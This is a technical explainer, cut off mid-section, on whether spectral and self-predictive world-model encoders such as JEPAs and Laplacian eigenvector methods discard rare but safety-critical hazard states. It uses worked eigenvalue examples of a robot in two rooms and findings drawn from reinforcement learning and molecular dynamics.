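# Do spectral world-model representations discard rare but safety-critical states?

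## What does it mean for a representation to discard a hazard?

A world model is a learned model that predicts what happens next, given the current state of an environment and an action. Robots and other agents plan by trying out actions in the model before carrying one out. Many recent world models use an encoder, usually a neural network, to turn each camera image into a short list of numbers called a representation. The model then predicts how that list will change, rather than predicting images directly. If the encoder drops something from the image, no later part of the system can use it.

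Many encoder training methods favour features that describe how the environment usually evolves. In idealised cases, these features are the leading eigenvectors of the environment's dynamics, and a representation that spans them is a spectral representation. A hazard is a state, or a feature of a state, that determines whether an action leads to serious harm. Hazards may have little to do with how the environment usually evolves, so these encoders might discard them. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) name the compression of hazard information as a safety concern for world models that plan in a compact learned space.

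### A robot in two rooms

In a simple example, a robot carries parcels between room A and room B. A hatch in the floor of room B is nearly always shut, but if it is open and the robot drives forward, the robot falls in. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is the robot's room and whether the hatch is open. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions. For a fixed policy, the *transition matrix* is the table of probabilities that each state leads to each other state.

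The *reward* is a number the designer attaches to each step, say +1 for a delivered parcel and −100 for a fall. The *value function* gives, for each state, the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this sum as $G_t = \sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a fall three steps away adds $-100 \times 0.9^3$, or about −73, to the sum.

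The robot has only camera images to work from. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design for using them, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts representations rather than pixels. The encoder turns an image into a representation $z_t$ of 192 numbers. A second network, the predictor, takes $z_t$ and an action and estimates $z_{t+1}$. To plan, a search procedure runs many action sequences through the predictor and keeps the one whose final representation is closest to that of a goal image. Training uses no rewards.

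Now for eigenvectors. Leave the hatch aside for a moment and suppose that at each step the robot stays in its room with probability 0.9 and crosses with probability 0.1:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

If we assign a number to each room, multiplying these numbers by $P$ gives the expected number one step later for each starting room. An *eigenvector* is an assignment that this multiplication only rescales, and its *eigenvalue* is the scaling factor. The assignment (1, 1) is unchanged, so its eigenvalue is 1. The assignment (1, −1), which distinguishes the rooms, becomes (0.8, −0.8), so its eigenvalue is 0.8. After ten steps the factor is $0.8^{10}$, about 0.11, so the robot's present room still helps slightly in predicting where it will be. A feature with eigenvalue 0.2 shrinks to 0.008 of its original size in three steps. The leading eigenvectors have the largest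 eigenvalues, so they describe the features that last longest. Adding the open hatch as a third state adds a third eigenvector, and its rank determines whether a representation that keeps only the leading eigenvectors includes it.

A short representation limits what can be recovered by scaling and adding its features. Assigning a number to each of $N$ states gives a list of $N$ numbers, and it takes $N$ independent features to build every such list this way. Shortness alone doesn't destroy information, because a single number could in principle hold a separate code for every state. But a short representation can still fail to distinguish states. For example, if the robot keeps only the leading eigenvector of the matrix above, it gets the number 1 in both rooms and can't tell which one it is in.

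An encoder is also meant to leave things out. Echchahed and Castro give the example of a self-driving car, which needs the positions of pedestrians but not the colour of the buildings. They note that too much information slows learning, while too little rules out the best policy. How much is enough depends on what the representation is used for. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, states as a proposition that a representation can be good enough for predicting future observations and still lack distinctions that affect which action is best. Wang and colleagues add that a feature that doesn't affect reward may still affect safety.

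### Four meanings of "rare"

People who call hazards rare can mean several things. A hazard may be seldom visited, so that it supplies a tiny share of the training data. It may be short-lived. It may occupy little of the image, like the thin obstacles and the contact between gripper and object that *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) gives as examples of small but decisive details. Or its next value may be hard to predict. These properties often go together, but each can occur without the other three:

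| Hazard | Seldom visited | Short-lived | Small in the image | Hard to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hatch stands open on one scheduled day a year, behind a large orange fence | yes | no | no | no |
| A full-height shutter in the doorway drops on every second step | no | yes | no | no |
| A thin wire hangs across the doorway in half of all runs, from start to finish | no | no | yes | no |
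| Whenever the robot enters room B, a coin toss decides whether a wall-sized press runs for the whole visit | no | no | no | yes |

The shutter shows why brevity and unpredictability need separate names. If a two-valued feature keeps its value with probability $p$ at each step, the assignment (1, −1) has eigenvalue $2p - 1$. This is 0.8 for the robot's room ($p = 0.9$), 0 for a fair coin ($p = 0.5$), and −1 for the shutter ($p = 0$). Each shutter position lasts only one step, but the next position is certain because the shutter always switches.

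Experiments tend to mix these properties, which affects what they can show. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) used a two-valued feature, drawn in a 3-by-3 corner of a 12-by-12 image, that determined the rewarded action. In the main runs, a fair coin flip chose its value at every step. The feature was therefore unpredictable, brief and fairly small, but each value appeared in half of the data, so the fact that it was discarded is not evidence about states that an agent seldom visits. *MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a simplified Pong game in which the ball is small and fast, but is always in play and moves by fixed rules. *Predictive Closure* (2026) argues that a JEPA can keep even an unpredictable traffic light if the light helps to predict other things.

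### Linear probes

Researchers usually test whether a representation encodes a property with a *linear probe*. They freeze the encoder, collect representations of situations where they know the answer (hatch open or shut), fit a weighted sum of the features that separates the two, and score it on new examples. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to 2015 studies of word representations.

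Plain accuracy is a poor score when the hazard is seldom present. If the hatch is open in 10 of 10,000 examples, a probe that always answers "shut" is right 99.9% of the time. *ContactGuard* (2026), which uses a probe on a frozen world model to predict failures just before a robot's gripper closes, gives one remedy. The probe computes

$$P(\text{fail} \mid z) = \sigma(w^\top z + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the fit weights each example by $N / (2N_c)$, with $N$ the number of examples and $N_c$ the number in its class. In the hatch data an "open" example would get weight 500 and a "shut" one about 0.5.

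A failed linear probe does not prove that the feature is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present from whether it is linearly readable, and warns that a very powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing structure that was already there. Even when a probe succeeds, it may have found leftover information in the representation that no later computation uses, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

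### Three degrees of loss

In the worst case, nothing can recover the feature from the representation. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, analyse safety filters, which check each planned action using only the representation. If the open hatch and the shut hatch have the same representation, any such filter must either allow driving forward in both cases, which lets the robot fall, or block it in both, which stops the robot from crossing a shut hatch. Mootz and colleagues also separate two causes of identical representations. If both situations produce the same camera image, no encoder can distinguish them. The loss counts against the representation only if the images differ, because then the encoder dropped the distinction and a second encoder working from the same images could restore it.

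A neural encoder almost never gives two different images exactly the same numbers, so experimenters call a feature lost when a strong nonlinear probe can't recover it. Karmann and colleagues ran this test on LeWorldModel in Pong, measuring error on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average. With default settings, the error was 0.003 for the game score and 0.999 for the ball. The same kind of probe recovered the ball from an encoder with random, untrained weights with an error of 0.143, so training removed information that was available at the start. A search over training settings brought the ball's error down to 0.163, so the loss was avoidable in this game.

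A milder loss leaves the feature recoverable, but only by a nonlinear readout. Maes and colleagues probed for the angle of a block that an agent pushes around a table. For PLDM, an earlier JEPA, the correlation between the probe's output and the true angle was 0.745 with a linear probe and 0.972 with a small neural network. For LeWorldModel, the correlations were 0.902 and 0.990. Both models encoded the angle, but a value function that is a weighted sum of features could recover it no more accurately than a linear probe.

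Finally, a feature can be easy to decode and still make almost no difference to the plan. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) studied a reproduction of LeWorldModel in a simulated world of two rooms joined by a door. A linear probe recovered the agent's position almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.9922, where 1 is perfect). But the planner scored each plan by the squared distance between representations, and this distance tracked real distance poorly, with a correlation of 0.426. The distance between representations stopped rising at about 80 units of real distance and fell beyond about 120. Singh replaced this score with one learned from the number of steps between recorded frames, and changed nothing else. For goals 100 steps away, the success rate rose from 26% to 98%.

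The same arithmetic applies to hazards, although that result concerns position and comes from one environment. In Singh's measurements, representations of far-apart positions were about 20 units apart, a squared distance of about 400. Suppose an open hatch shifted the representation by one unit, at right angles to the shifts that position causes. A probe could detect the open hatch without error, but the shift would raise the planner's cost only from 400 to 401.

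We can't tell from a crash alone which of these went wrong. Wang and colleagues assign each failure to the earliest point where something goes wrong with the safety-relevant information. This separates hazards missing from the training data, hazards lost in compression, and known risks that the planner ignores. They accept that for many failures nobody can identify that point.

### Collapse and selective loss

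*Collapse* happens when an encoder gives nearly the same output for every input. Training on prediction alone encourages it, because a constant output is perfectly predictable. LeWorldModel counters it with a second training term that pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction. This term doesn't specify which features produce the spread, so the encoder could satisfy it using only the robot's position and the pattern on the walls, and discard the hatch.

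In Pendharkar's experiment, a linear probe found the coin-flip feature with 51% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Yet the *effective rank* of the representations, which is roughly the number of independent directions in use, stayed between 38 and 42, so the encoder was producing varied output that lacked this one feature. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) similarly reports a model whose probe score was near zero although its effective rank was not. Karmann and colleagues found that the training loss did not reveal the missing features either.

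*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) calls an encoder of this sort "lazy". In its test, a planner had to steer one ball past another. Distances between representations correlated with the position of the free-moving ball (rank correlation 0.40) but not with the position of the ball the planner controlled (−0.0008). This is weaker evidence of loss than a failed probe, because distances between representations in Singh's model also matched position poorly, yet a probe could read the position almost perfectly.

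### The hypothesis

Some methods train an encoder to capture the dominant structure of an environment: what happens often, lasts long, fills the image or follows predictably from the present. The hypothesis is that when the encoder has too few features to keep everything, these methods systematically underweight hazards. This means that they keep hazard features less well than the features of ordinary operation, to any of the three degrees above, and that the training objective causes this, rather than one unlucky run.

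These objectives don't include the size of the harm, so a hazard is kept or discarded by the same criteria as any other feature. If the hypothesis is right for the reason given, a harmless feature that is just as rare, brief, small or unpredictable should also be discarded, and a hazard that is common, lasting, large and predictable should be kept. The hypothesis concerns only hazards that occur in the training data and show up in the observations, since no choice of features could preserve the others.

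## Which states do the leading eigenvectors describe?

Researchers used eigenvectors of an environment's dynamics as features well before deep world models existed. In *Proto-value Functions*, Mahadevan and Maggioni (2007) wanted one set of features from which an agent could build the value function for any reward, so they computed the features from the agent's movements and ignored rewards. Their method is simple enough to work through by hand on the two-room example with a hazard added. There, a hazard's place among the eigenvectors depends on how long it lasts and hardly at all on how rare it is.

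### Proto-value functions

The agent wanders at random, and the algorithm draws a graph of where it went. Each state is a node, and an edge links two states if the agent moved directly from one to the other. Let $W$ be the table of edge weights, with 1 for each linked pair and 0 for every other pair. Let $D$ be the diagonal table that lists each state's total edge weight. The *graph Laplacian* is

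$$L = D - W,$$

which many papers write as $L = D - A$. The algorithm computes the eigenvectors of $L$ and keeps those with the smallest eigenvalues. These are the proto-value functions.

A small eigenvalue means that the feature is smooth, in the sense that it changes little from one state to the next. For any feature $f$,

$$f^\top L f = \sum_{(u,v)} w_{uv}\,\big(f(u)-f(v)\big)^2,$$

where the sum runs over the edges. Take a grid with two rooms and a one-cell doorway. A feature that equals −1 throughout one room, 0 in the doorway and +1 throughout the other room changes only at the two edges of the doorway, so its sum is 2. A chequerboard of −1s and +1s changes by 2 at every edge, so each edge in the grid adds 4. Among features of equal length, the smoothest eigenvectors have the smallest sums, subject to being perpendicular to one another. The very smoothest is a constant, which says nothing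 about where the agent is.

The previous section called these the leading features. Mahadevan and Maggioni mostly use a rescaled Laplacian, $D^{-1/2} L D^{-1/2}$. For each of its eigenvalues $\lambda$, a random walk on the graph has the eigenvalue $1 - \lambda$. The smallest Laplacian eigenvalues therefore correspond to the largest eigenvalues of the walk, so the smoothest features decay most slowly under the walk.

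Mahadevan and Maggioni tested this on a grid of 57 open cells that form two rooms and a doorway. The agent made 3,463 random moves. The second eigenvector was negative in every cell of one room and positive in every cell of the other, though the algorithm's input did not label the rooms. The third varied within only one of the rooms. With about 20 features per action, the agent learned a nearly optimal route to a goal.

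The rooms come first because the doorway is a bottleneck. For a set of states $S$, divide the weight of the edges that leave $S$ by the total edge weight of the states in $S$, or of the states outside it if that is smaller. The *Cheeger constant* $h$ is the lowest ratio that any set achieves. In the grid, the best set is one whole room, since it contains many edges and only the doorway leads out. A classical inequality, which Mahadevan and Maggioni quote, ties $h$ to the first nonzero eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ of the rescaled Laplacian:

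$$2h \ge \lambda_1 > \frac{h^2}{2}.$$

An eigenvalue can be very small only if there is a set of states that the agent seldom leaves, and any such set guarantees a small eigenvalue. Later eigenvectors capture finer differences, down to those between neighbouring cells.

### Estimating the eigenvectors from samples

A robot with a camera has far too many states for a table, since the cost of computing eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of states. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2018), in *The Laplacian in RL*, instead trained a neural network on pairs of consecutive states. The network outputs $d$ features $f_1, \dots, f_d$, and training minimises

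$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{d} \big(f_k(s_t) - f_k(s_{t+1})\big)^2\Big]$$

plus a penalty that keeps the features perpendicular and of unit length. The first term pulls the representations of consecutive states together. The penalty compares states drawn independently from the data and pushes their representations apart, which prevents collapse.

Sampling also changes the graph. Mahadevan and Maggioni gave an edge the same weight whether the agent used it once or a thousand times, whereas in Wu and colleagues' objective each transition counts as often as it occurs. Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting Laplacian as

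$$L = I - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(P + \Phi^{-1}P^\top\Phi\right),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $P$ is the transition matrix and $\Phi$ is the diagonal table of the share of time that the agent spends in each state. $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and $\Phi^{-1}P^\top\Phi$ gives the probabilities of the previous one. Giorgi and colleagues warn that some papers leave out $\Phi$ and average $P$ with its plain transpose, which is correct only under strong assumptions such as a symmetric $P$. This matters for rare states, as the example below shows.

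*Proper Laplacian Representation Learning* (Gomez, Bowling and Machado, 2023) identifies further faults in the sampled objectives. Training could settle on an arbitrary rotation of the eigenvectors, it did not recover the eigenvalues, and researchers could tune its settings only by comparing the output with the true eigenvectors, which they wouldn't have in a new environment. The paper's replacement, ALLO, recovers both eigenvectors and eigenvalues. A rotation mixes the kept features but spans the same space, so a linear probe can read the same information, but it does affect methods that rescale each eigenvector separately.

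*Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (Shehmar, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) uses ALLO to learn these features, groups states into regions and searches for a route from region to region. The planner beat common model-free methods on a set of goal-reaching tasks. It predicts the next state in the original state space and uses Laplacian features for distances and subgoals. A hazard missing from those features could therefore still appear in the predictions, but it would not by itself affect the estimated distance to the goal.

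### A hazard added to the two rooms

Now suppose that the robot's wheel can drop into the open hatch. Call this state H. From either room, the robot enters H with probability $p$ at each step. Otherwise it stays in its room with probability 0.95 and crosses to the other with probability 0.05, which gives the room feature an eigenvalue of 0.9 when there is no hazard. From H, the robot gets free with probability $q$ at each step and returns to a random room. With the states in the order A, B, H,

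$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95(1-p) & 0.05(1-p) & p \\ 0.05(1-p) & 0.95(1-p) & p \\ q/2 & q/2 & 1-q \end{pmatrix}.$$

We can find all three eigenvectors by hand:

- The constant $(1, 1, 1)$ has eigenvalue 1, because each row of $P$ sums to 1.
- The room feature $(1, -1, 0)$ has eigenvalue $0.9(1-p)$. Multiplying it by the first row gives $0.95(1-p) - 0.05(1-p)$, and multiplying it by the last gives $q/2 - q/2 = 0$.
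- The hazard feature $(-p, -p, q)$ has eigenvalue $1-p-q$. Multiplying it by the first row gives $-p(1-p) + pq = -p(1-p-q)$, and multiplying it by the last gives $-pq + q(1-q) = q(1-p-q)$.

The robot moves from each state to each other state as often as it moves back, so Giorgi and colleagues' Laplacian is $I - P$. It has the same eigenvectors as $P$, and its eigenvalues are 1 minus those of $P$.

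In one version of the hatch, the wheel always rolls free on the step after it drops in. In the other, the wheel gets stuck a hundredth as often, but for a hundred steps on average.

| | Brief hazard | Lasting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of entering, $p$ | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Probability of leaving, $q$ | 1 | 0.01 |
| Visits per million steps | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| Share of time in H | 0.0999% | 0.0999% |
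| Eigenvalue of the constant | 1 | 1 |
| Eigenvalue of the room feature | 0.8991 | 0.89999 |
| Eigenvalue of the hazard feature | −0.001 | 0.98999 |
| Two leading features | constant, room | constant, hazard |

The share of time, $p/(p+q)$, is the same in both columns because $p$ and $q$ change by the same factor from one column to the other. Yet a two-feature representation drops the brief hazard and keeps the lasting one, even though the robot enters the brief one a hundred times as often.

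The reason is the Cheeger ratio, which is the weight of the edges leaving a region divided by the region's total weight. In the frequency-weighted graph, the total weight of H is the share of time the robot spends there, and the weight of the edges leaving H is that share times $q$. The ratio is therefore $q$, however little time the robot spends in H. It is 1 for the brief hazard, 0.01 for the lasting one, and about 0.05 for a room, so by this measure the lasting hazard is better separated than either room. The hazard feature outranks the room feature whenever $1-p-q$ exceeds $0.9(1-p)$. For small $p$, this means $q$ is below about 0.1, or the hazard lasts more than ten steps on average.

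The original graph of 0s and 1s does not show this difference. All three states are linked to one another in both versions, so $L$ has eigenvalues 0, 3 and 3, and the room and hazard features tie. Leaving $\Phi$ out of the weighted Laplacian causes another error. For the brief hazard, the average of $P$ and its plain transpose has a leading eigenvalue of about 1.11, and the constant vector is no longer an eigenvector.

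### What remains of the dropped hazard

With the brief hazard, the two kept features are the constant and the room feature $f$, which equals 1 in room A, −1 in room B and 0 at H. A linear readout $w_0 + w_1 f$ gives $w_0 + w_1$ in room A, $w_0 - w_1$ in room B and $w_0$ at H, so its value at H is always the average of its values in the two rooms. If a linear danger score is 0 in both rooms, it is also 0 at H.

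A nonlinear readout such as $1 - f^2$ can do better, since it equals 0 in both rooms and 1 at the hazard. This is the milder loss described in the previous section.

A readout can identify the open hatch here only because there are just three states. Suppose we add a doorway between the rooms, which the robot always leaves after one step, entering either room with equal probability. By symmetry, the room feature is 0 in the doorway, as it is at the open hatch. The doorway feature is as short-lived as the hazard feature, so a representation with two features drops both. The doorway and the open hatch then have the same representation, and no readout can distinguish them.

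An eigenvector's value at a state is the average of its values at the next states, divided by the eigenvalue. If the robot leaves a state at once, that state's coordinates are therefore determined by the coordinates of the states that follow. If a dangerous state and a harmless one lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, they have equal values on every eigenvector whose eigenvalue isn't zero.

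Dropping eigenvectors also distorts the distances between states. In *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) divide each eigenvector by the square root of its Laplacian eigenvalue. When all the eigenvectors are present, the squared distance between two states is proportional to their *commute time*, the expected number of steps for a round trip between them. In their mazes, a few eigenvectors were enough to guide an agent to a goal. In the brief-hazard example, a round trip takes about 1,011 steps between room A and the hazard, and about 40 between the two rooms. Without the hazard eigenvector, the corresponding squared distances become about 10 and 40, which places the hazard midway between the rooms even though it is the hardest state to reach.

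When the hazard is lasting, a linear readout of the two kept features can flag it perfectly, but both rooms have the same representation, so the robot can't tell which room it is in. In a world with three states, a third feature would solve this. In a larger environment, every lasting hazard competes with every lasting harmless distinction to be among the kept features.

### Fatal hazards and restarts

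A fall that destroys the robot lasts forever, so $q = 0$ and the hazard eigenvalue is $1-p$, or 0.999 for $p = 0.001$. This is larger than the room feature's eigenvalue, and the hazard feature becomes a clean indicator that separates H from both rooms. A rarer fatal hazard has a larger eigenvalue.

Chemists use a similar construction. *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (2026) describes a "stopped" transition operator, for which each simulated trajectory ends when it reaches a chosen end state. The operator's dominant eigenvalue approaches 1 when trajectories take a long time to reach an end state.

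But training data may not record a fatal hazard this way. In the grid experiments of Mahadevan and Maggioni, and in those of Giorgi and colleagues, the agent restarts in a random cell after it reaches the goal. If a simulator does the same after a crash, and the algorithm treats the restart as an ordinary transition, then $q = 1$ and the crash is the brief hazard in the table. A loss that is permanent in the real world would then have an eigenvalue near zero in the data because of how the designer handled restarts.

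### Regimes that the system never leaves

If we shrink $p$ and $q$ by the same factor, the lasting hazard still occupies 0.0999% of the time, but its eigenvalue $1-p-q$ rises towards 1. *Koopman Invariants as Drivers of Emergent Time-Series Clustering in Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Ruiz-Morales, Vanoost and colleagues, 2025, for AAAI 2026) gives a theorem for the limit, in which the system never leaves the kind of behaviour it started in.

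A *regime* is one kind of behaviour, and the data are a mixture of $r$ regimes with positive weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_r$. The *indicator* of a regime is the feature that equals 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere. The *Koopman operator* turns a feature into its expected value a fixed number of steps later, which for a finite set of states is the same as multiplying by a power of $P$. If the system never leaves its regime, each indicator keeps its value over time and is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. This holds for any positive weight, so a regime that supplies one example in a million has the same eigenvalue as one that supplies half the data.

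Ruiz-Morales and colleagues then prove that an encoder whose features are these indicators minimises an idealised JEPA loss. The proof assumes that:

- regimes never mix;
- the predictor is linear;
- the representation has at least as many features as there are regimes;
- the slowly updated copy of the encoder that supplies the training targets is practically identical to the encoder itself.

For hazards, the statement about eigenvalues is more useful than the one about training. The indicators bring the loss to zero because they are perfectly predictable, but the same is true of a constant and of features that merge a rare hazardous regime with a common harmless one. The theorem shows that an encoder can keep the rare regime without predicting less accurately, but a loss of zero doesn't guarantee that it does. The assumption about the number of features also matters. With 200 permanent regimes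 and 192 features, all the indicators tie at eigenvalue 1, and the eigenvalues don't determine which distinctions are lost.

The experiment did not test the effect of weight. Ruiz-Morales and colleagues generated 10,000 sequences for each of 18 kinds of signal (regimes), including sine waves, square waves, trends and random processes, so every regime had the same weight. Their encoder had 32 features. They grouped the representations into 18 clusters and measured *purity*, the share of examples that belong to the most common regime in their cluster. Purity was 65% for the JEPA and 39% for an autoencoder with the same encoder design, trained to reconstruct its input.

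Ruiz-Morales and colleagues also trained a version with a linear predictor that started as the identity matrix, which leaves a representation unchanged. After training, the predictor differed from the identity by only 2.3%, as the theorem predicts for features that never change. A randomly initialized predictor reached the same loss with a mixed version of the features. They note that real signals often drift gradually between regimes, which their assumptions exclude.

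### Rare events in molecular dynamics

Computational chemists have studied the lasting case for years, because they use slow eigenvectors specifically to find rare events. A simulated protein may spend a very long time in one stable shape, jiggling constantly, and then switch quickly to another. The jiggling fills nearly all of the data, but the switch is what the chemist wants to understand. An eigenfunction (the name for an eigenvector when the states are continuous) with an eigenvalue near 1 is nearly constant within each stable shape and differs between them. Chemists convert the eigenvalue into a timescale,

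$$t = -\frac{\tau}{\ln|\lambda|},$$

where $\tau$ is the time between the two snapshots compared. With $\tau$ equal to one step, the room feature in the example has a timescale of about 9.5 steps, and the lasting hazard has one of about 99.

*VAMPnets for deep learning of molecular kinetics* (Mardt, Pasquali and colleagues, 2017) trained neural networks to find such features. A VAMPnet takes the atoms' positions at two times and outputs the degree to which each snapshot belongs to each of a few states. Training maximises a score, which for a system in equilibrium is the sum of the squared eigenvalues that the outputs capture. A network with few outputs scores highest by separating the shapes that the molecule switches between most slowly.

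For alanine dipeptide, a small test molecule, a network with two outputs divided the data at the slowest transition, and a third output added the next distinction. For the protein NTL9, two outputs separated folded from unfolded shapes, and five outputs also distinguished an intermediate stage of folding and a misfolded state. In these examples, limiting the number of outputs favours rare transitions, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis about hazards might suggest.

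These successes concern rare switches between lasting states. The shapes a molecule passes through during a switch are brief, and the leading eigenvectors represent them as they do the brief hazard. In a simplified folding model, the VAMPnet assigned shapes between folded and unfolded partly to each state, just as the room feature gives the hatch a value between those of the rooms. In alanine dipeptide, a network with eight outputs had begun to assign separate outputs to such transition regions.

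Other methods approximate the same eigenfunctions. ISOKANN, used in *Revealing the Atomistic Mechanism of Rare Events in Molecular Dynamics* (2025), repeatedly applies the dynamics to a learned feature. This alone would turn every feature into a constant, so the algorithm shifts and rescales the feature after each round, and the feature ends up describing the slowest process. *MSMs, Collective Variables, and Effective Dynamics* (Schütte, 2026) groups VAMPnets, ISOKANN and older methods into one family because they all approximate the same operator with different sets of functions.

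The methods differ in how they treat negative eigenvalues. The shutter in the previous section switches at every step and has eigenvalue −1. Its Laplacian eigenvalue is 2, the largest possible, so a method that keeps the smoothest features drops it first. The VAMPnet score squares the eigenvalues, so −1 counts as much as 1, and the shutter would be among the first features kept. This seldom matters in molecular simulations, where Chen, Sidky and Ferguson (2019), in *Nonlinear Discovery of Slow Molecular Modes using State-Free Reversible VAMPnets*, regard a negative eigenvalue as a sign of inadequate data or a poor model. For a robot among machines that alternate between two states, the choice of method could determine whether the representation keeps a perfectly predictable hazard.

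Training can miss a feature with a large eigenvalue if the process it describes is rare in the data, even if that rarity does not affect the eigenvalue. Mardt and colleagues trained VAMPnets with six outputs on alanine dipeptide and counted a run as successful if it found the three slowest processes. Even with well-chosen time gaps, fewer than 40% of runs succeeded, mainly because many missed the third-slowest process, which occurs rarely in the data.

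The networks also failed for another reason. Chen and colleagues designed a successor to VAMPnets that outputs unrestricted numbers instead of degrees of membership. They trained 100 networks of each kind on the same molecule, and 70% of the new networks recovered the leading eigenfunctions, compared with 29% of the VAMPnets. They attribute much of this gain to the new output layer, which has nothing to do with how often the molecule switches.

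## Do self-predictive methods learn these eigenvectors?

A JEPA's encoder learns to produce representations whose next values are easy to predict from the present ones. This training doesn't calculate eigenvectors, but Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that under idealised conditions it moves the features towards the leading eigenvectors of the transition matrix. Those conditions exclude some of what makes hazards difficult, and other versions of the training favour slightly different features.

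### The training step and its trivial solution

Each training step takes two consecutive observations, $x$ and $y$, and encodes them as $z(x)$ and $z(y)$. The predictor estimates $z(y)$ from $z(x)$ and, in most world models, the action. Training then adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the squared distance between the estimate and $z(y)$.

An encoder can make this error zero by giving the same output for every observation. In value learning, the target includes real rewards, which rule this solution out, but in self-predictive learning the target comes entirely from the encoder. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) calls this constant output complete collapse and distinguishes it from dimensional collapse, in which the outputs vary along only a few directions.

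Researchers prevent collapse in several ways, often in combination:

- A *stop-gradient* makes the update treat the target $z(y)$ as a fixed list of numbers. The encoder can then change to make better predictions, but not to make the target easier.
- A fast predictor adapts almost fully to the current encoder before the encoder moves again.
- A slowly updated copy of the encoder supplies the targets.
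- Variance and covariance penalties, as in the method VICReg, raise the loss when a feature varies too little or when two features overlap.
- SIGReg, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced, projects the representations onto random directions and penalises any difference between the projected values and a standard bell curve.

LeWorldModel uses SIGReg as its only safeguard against collapse, and *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) describes LeWorldModel as the first JEPA world model to train stably from pixels this way. The choice of safeguard helps determine which features the encoder learns.

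### Why the features stay apart

Tang and colleagues replace the encoder and predictor networks with matrices. The encoder is a matrix $Z$ with a row for each state and a column for each of the $k$ features, and the predictor is a $k \times k$ matrix $M$. For a fixed policy with transition matrix $P$, the predicted next representations are $ZM$ and the true expected ones are $PZ$. Let $R = ZM - PZ$ be the error, and suppose every state appears equally often in the data.

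The fast predictor always has the best possible $M$ for the current $Z$. The remaining error is then perpendicular to every feature, because otherwise a different $M$ would reduce it:

$$Z^\top R = 0.$$

With a stop-gradient, the encoder changes only through its effect on the prediction $ZM$. Writing $\dot Z$ for the rate of change during training, and ignoring a constant factor,

$$\dot Z = -R M^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Z^\top \dot Z = -(Z^\top R)\,M^\top = 0.$$

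The matrix $Z^\top Z$, which Tang and colleagues call the covariance of the representation, holds the squared length of each feature and the overlap between each pair. Its rate of change, $\dot Z^\top Z + Z^\top \dot Z$, is zero, so training conserves it. Features that start out different can't merge or shrink to nothing. The proof also holds when some states appear more often than others.

Tang and colleagues simulated a small model with two features in 100 random environments. The features gradually aligned when the team removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) extends the conservation result to predictors that use actions, to partly observed environments and to slowly updated target encoders, but still only for linear models.

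A single feature can still become constant under this theorem. For example, suppose one feature is trained on the two-room matrix from the start of the report, which has eigenvalues 1 and 0.8. From almost any starting point, the feature ends up with the same value in both rooms, even though its length stays the same, as the theorem requires.

### Which features training favours

For the link to eigenvectors, Tang and colleagues assume that the features start out perpendicular and of unit length, that every state appears equally often, and that $P$ is symmetric. The best predictor is then $M = Z^\top P Z$, and the encoder changes according to

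$$\dot Z = (I - ZZ^\top)\,P Z M^\top.$$

The factor $I - ZZ^\top$ removes the part of $PZ$ that already lies in the span of the features $Z$, so only the remainder changes the features. If the features span a set of eigenvectors of $P$, the remainder is zero and training stops.

To see which eigenvectors training favours, consider the trace objective $f = \mathrm{Tr}(M^\top M)$, the sum of the squared entries of $M$. With $A = PZM^\top$, differentiating gives

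$$\frac{df}{dt} = 4\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(A^\top (I - ZZ^\top) A\big) \ge 0.$$

The right-hand side adds up the squared lengths of the parts of $A$ that the features can't express, so it is never negative. If the features are $k$ eigenvectors, $f$ is the sum of their squared eigenvalues. Therefore $f$ is largest for the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues.

$f$ squares the eigenvalues, as the VAMPnet score does, so the shutter that switches at every step is again among the first features to keep. A fair coin flip has eigenvalue 0, so it adds nothing to $f$.

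The symmetry assumption, however, nearly excludes rare states. Each row of a transition matrix sums to 1. If the matrix is symmetric, each column does too, and an agent that can get from any state to any other spends equal time in all of them. A hazard can then be rare only if there are many states, such as a thousand. The two-room example with the hatch isn't symmetric, because the robot enters the hatch with probability 0.001 and leaves it for each room with probability 0.5, so this theorem doesn't establish that self-prediction finds that example's eigenvectors.

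### When training ends elsewhere

An objective that never decreases can still stop short of its maximum. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix},$$

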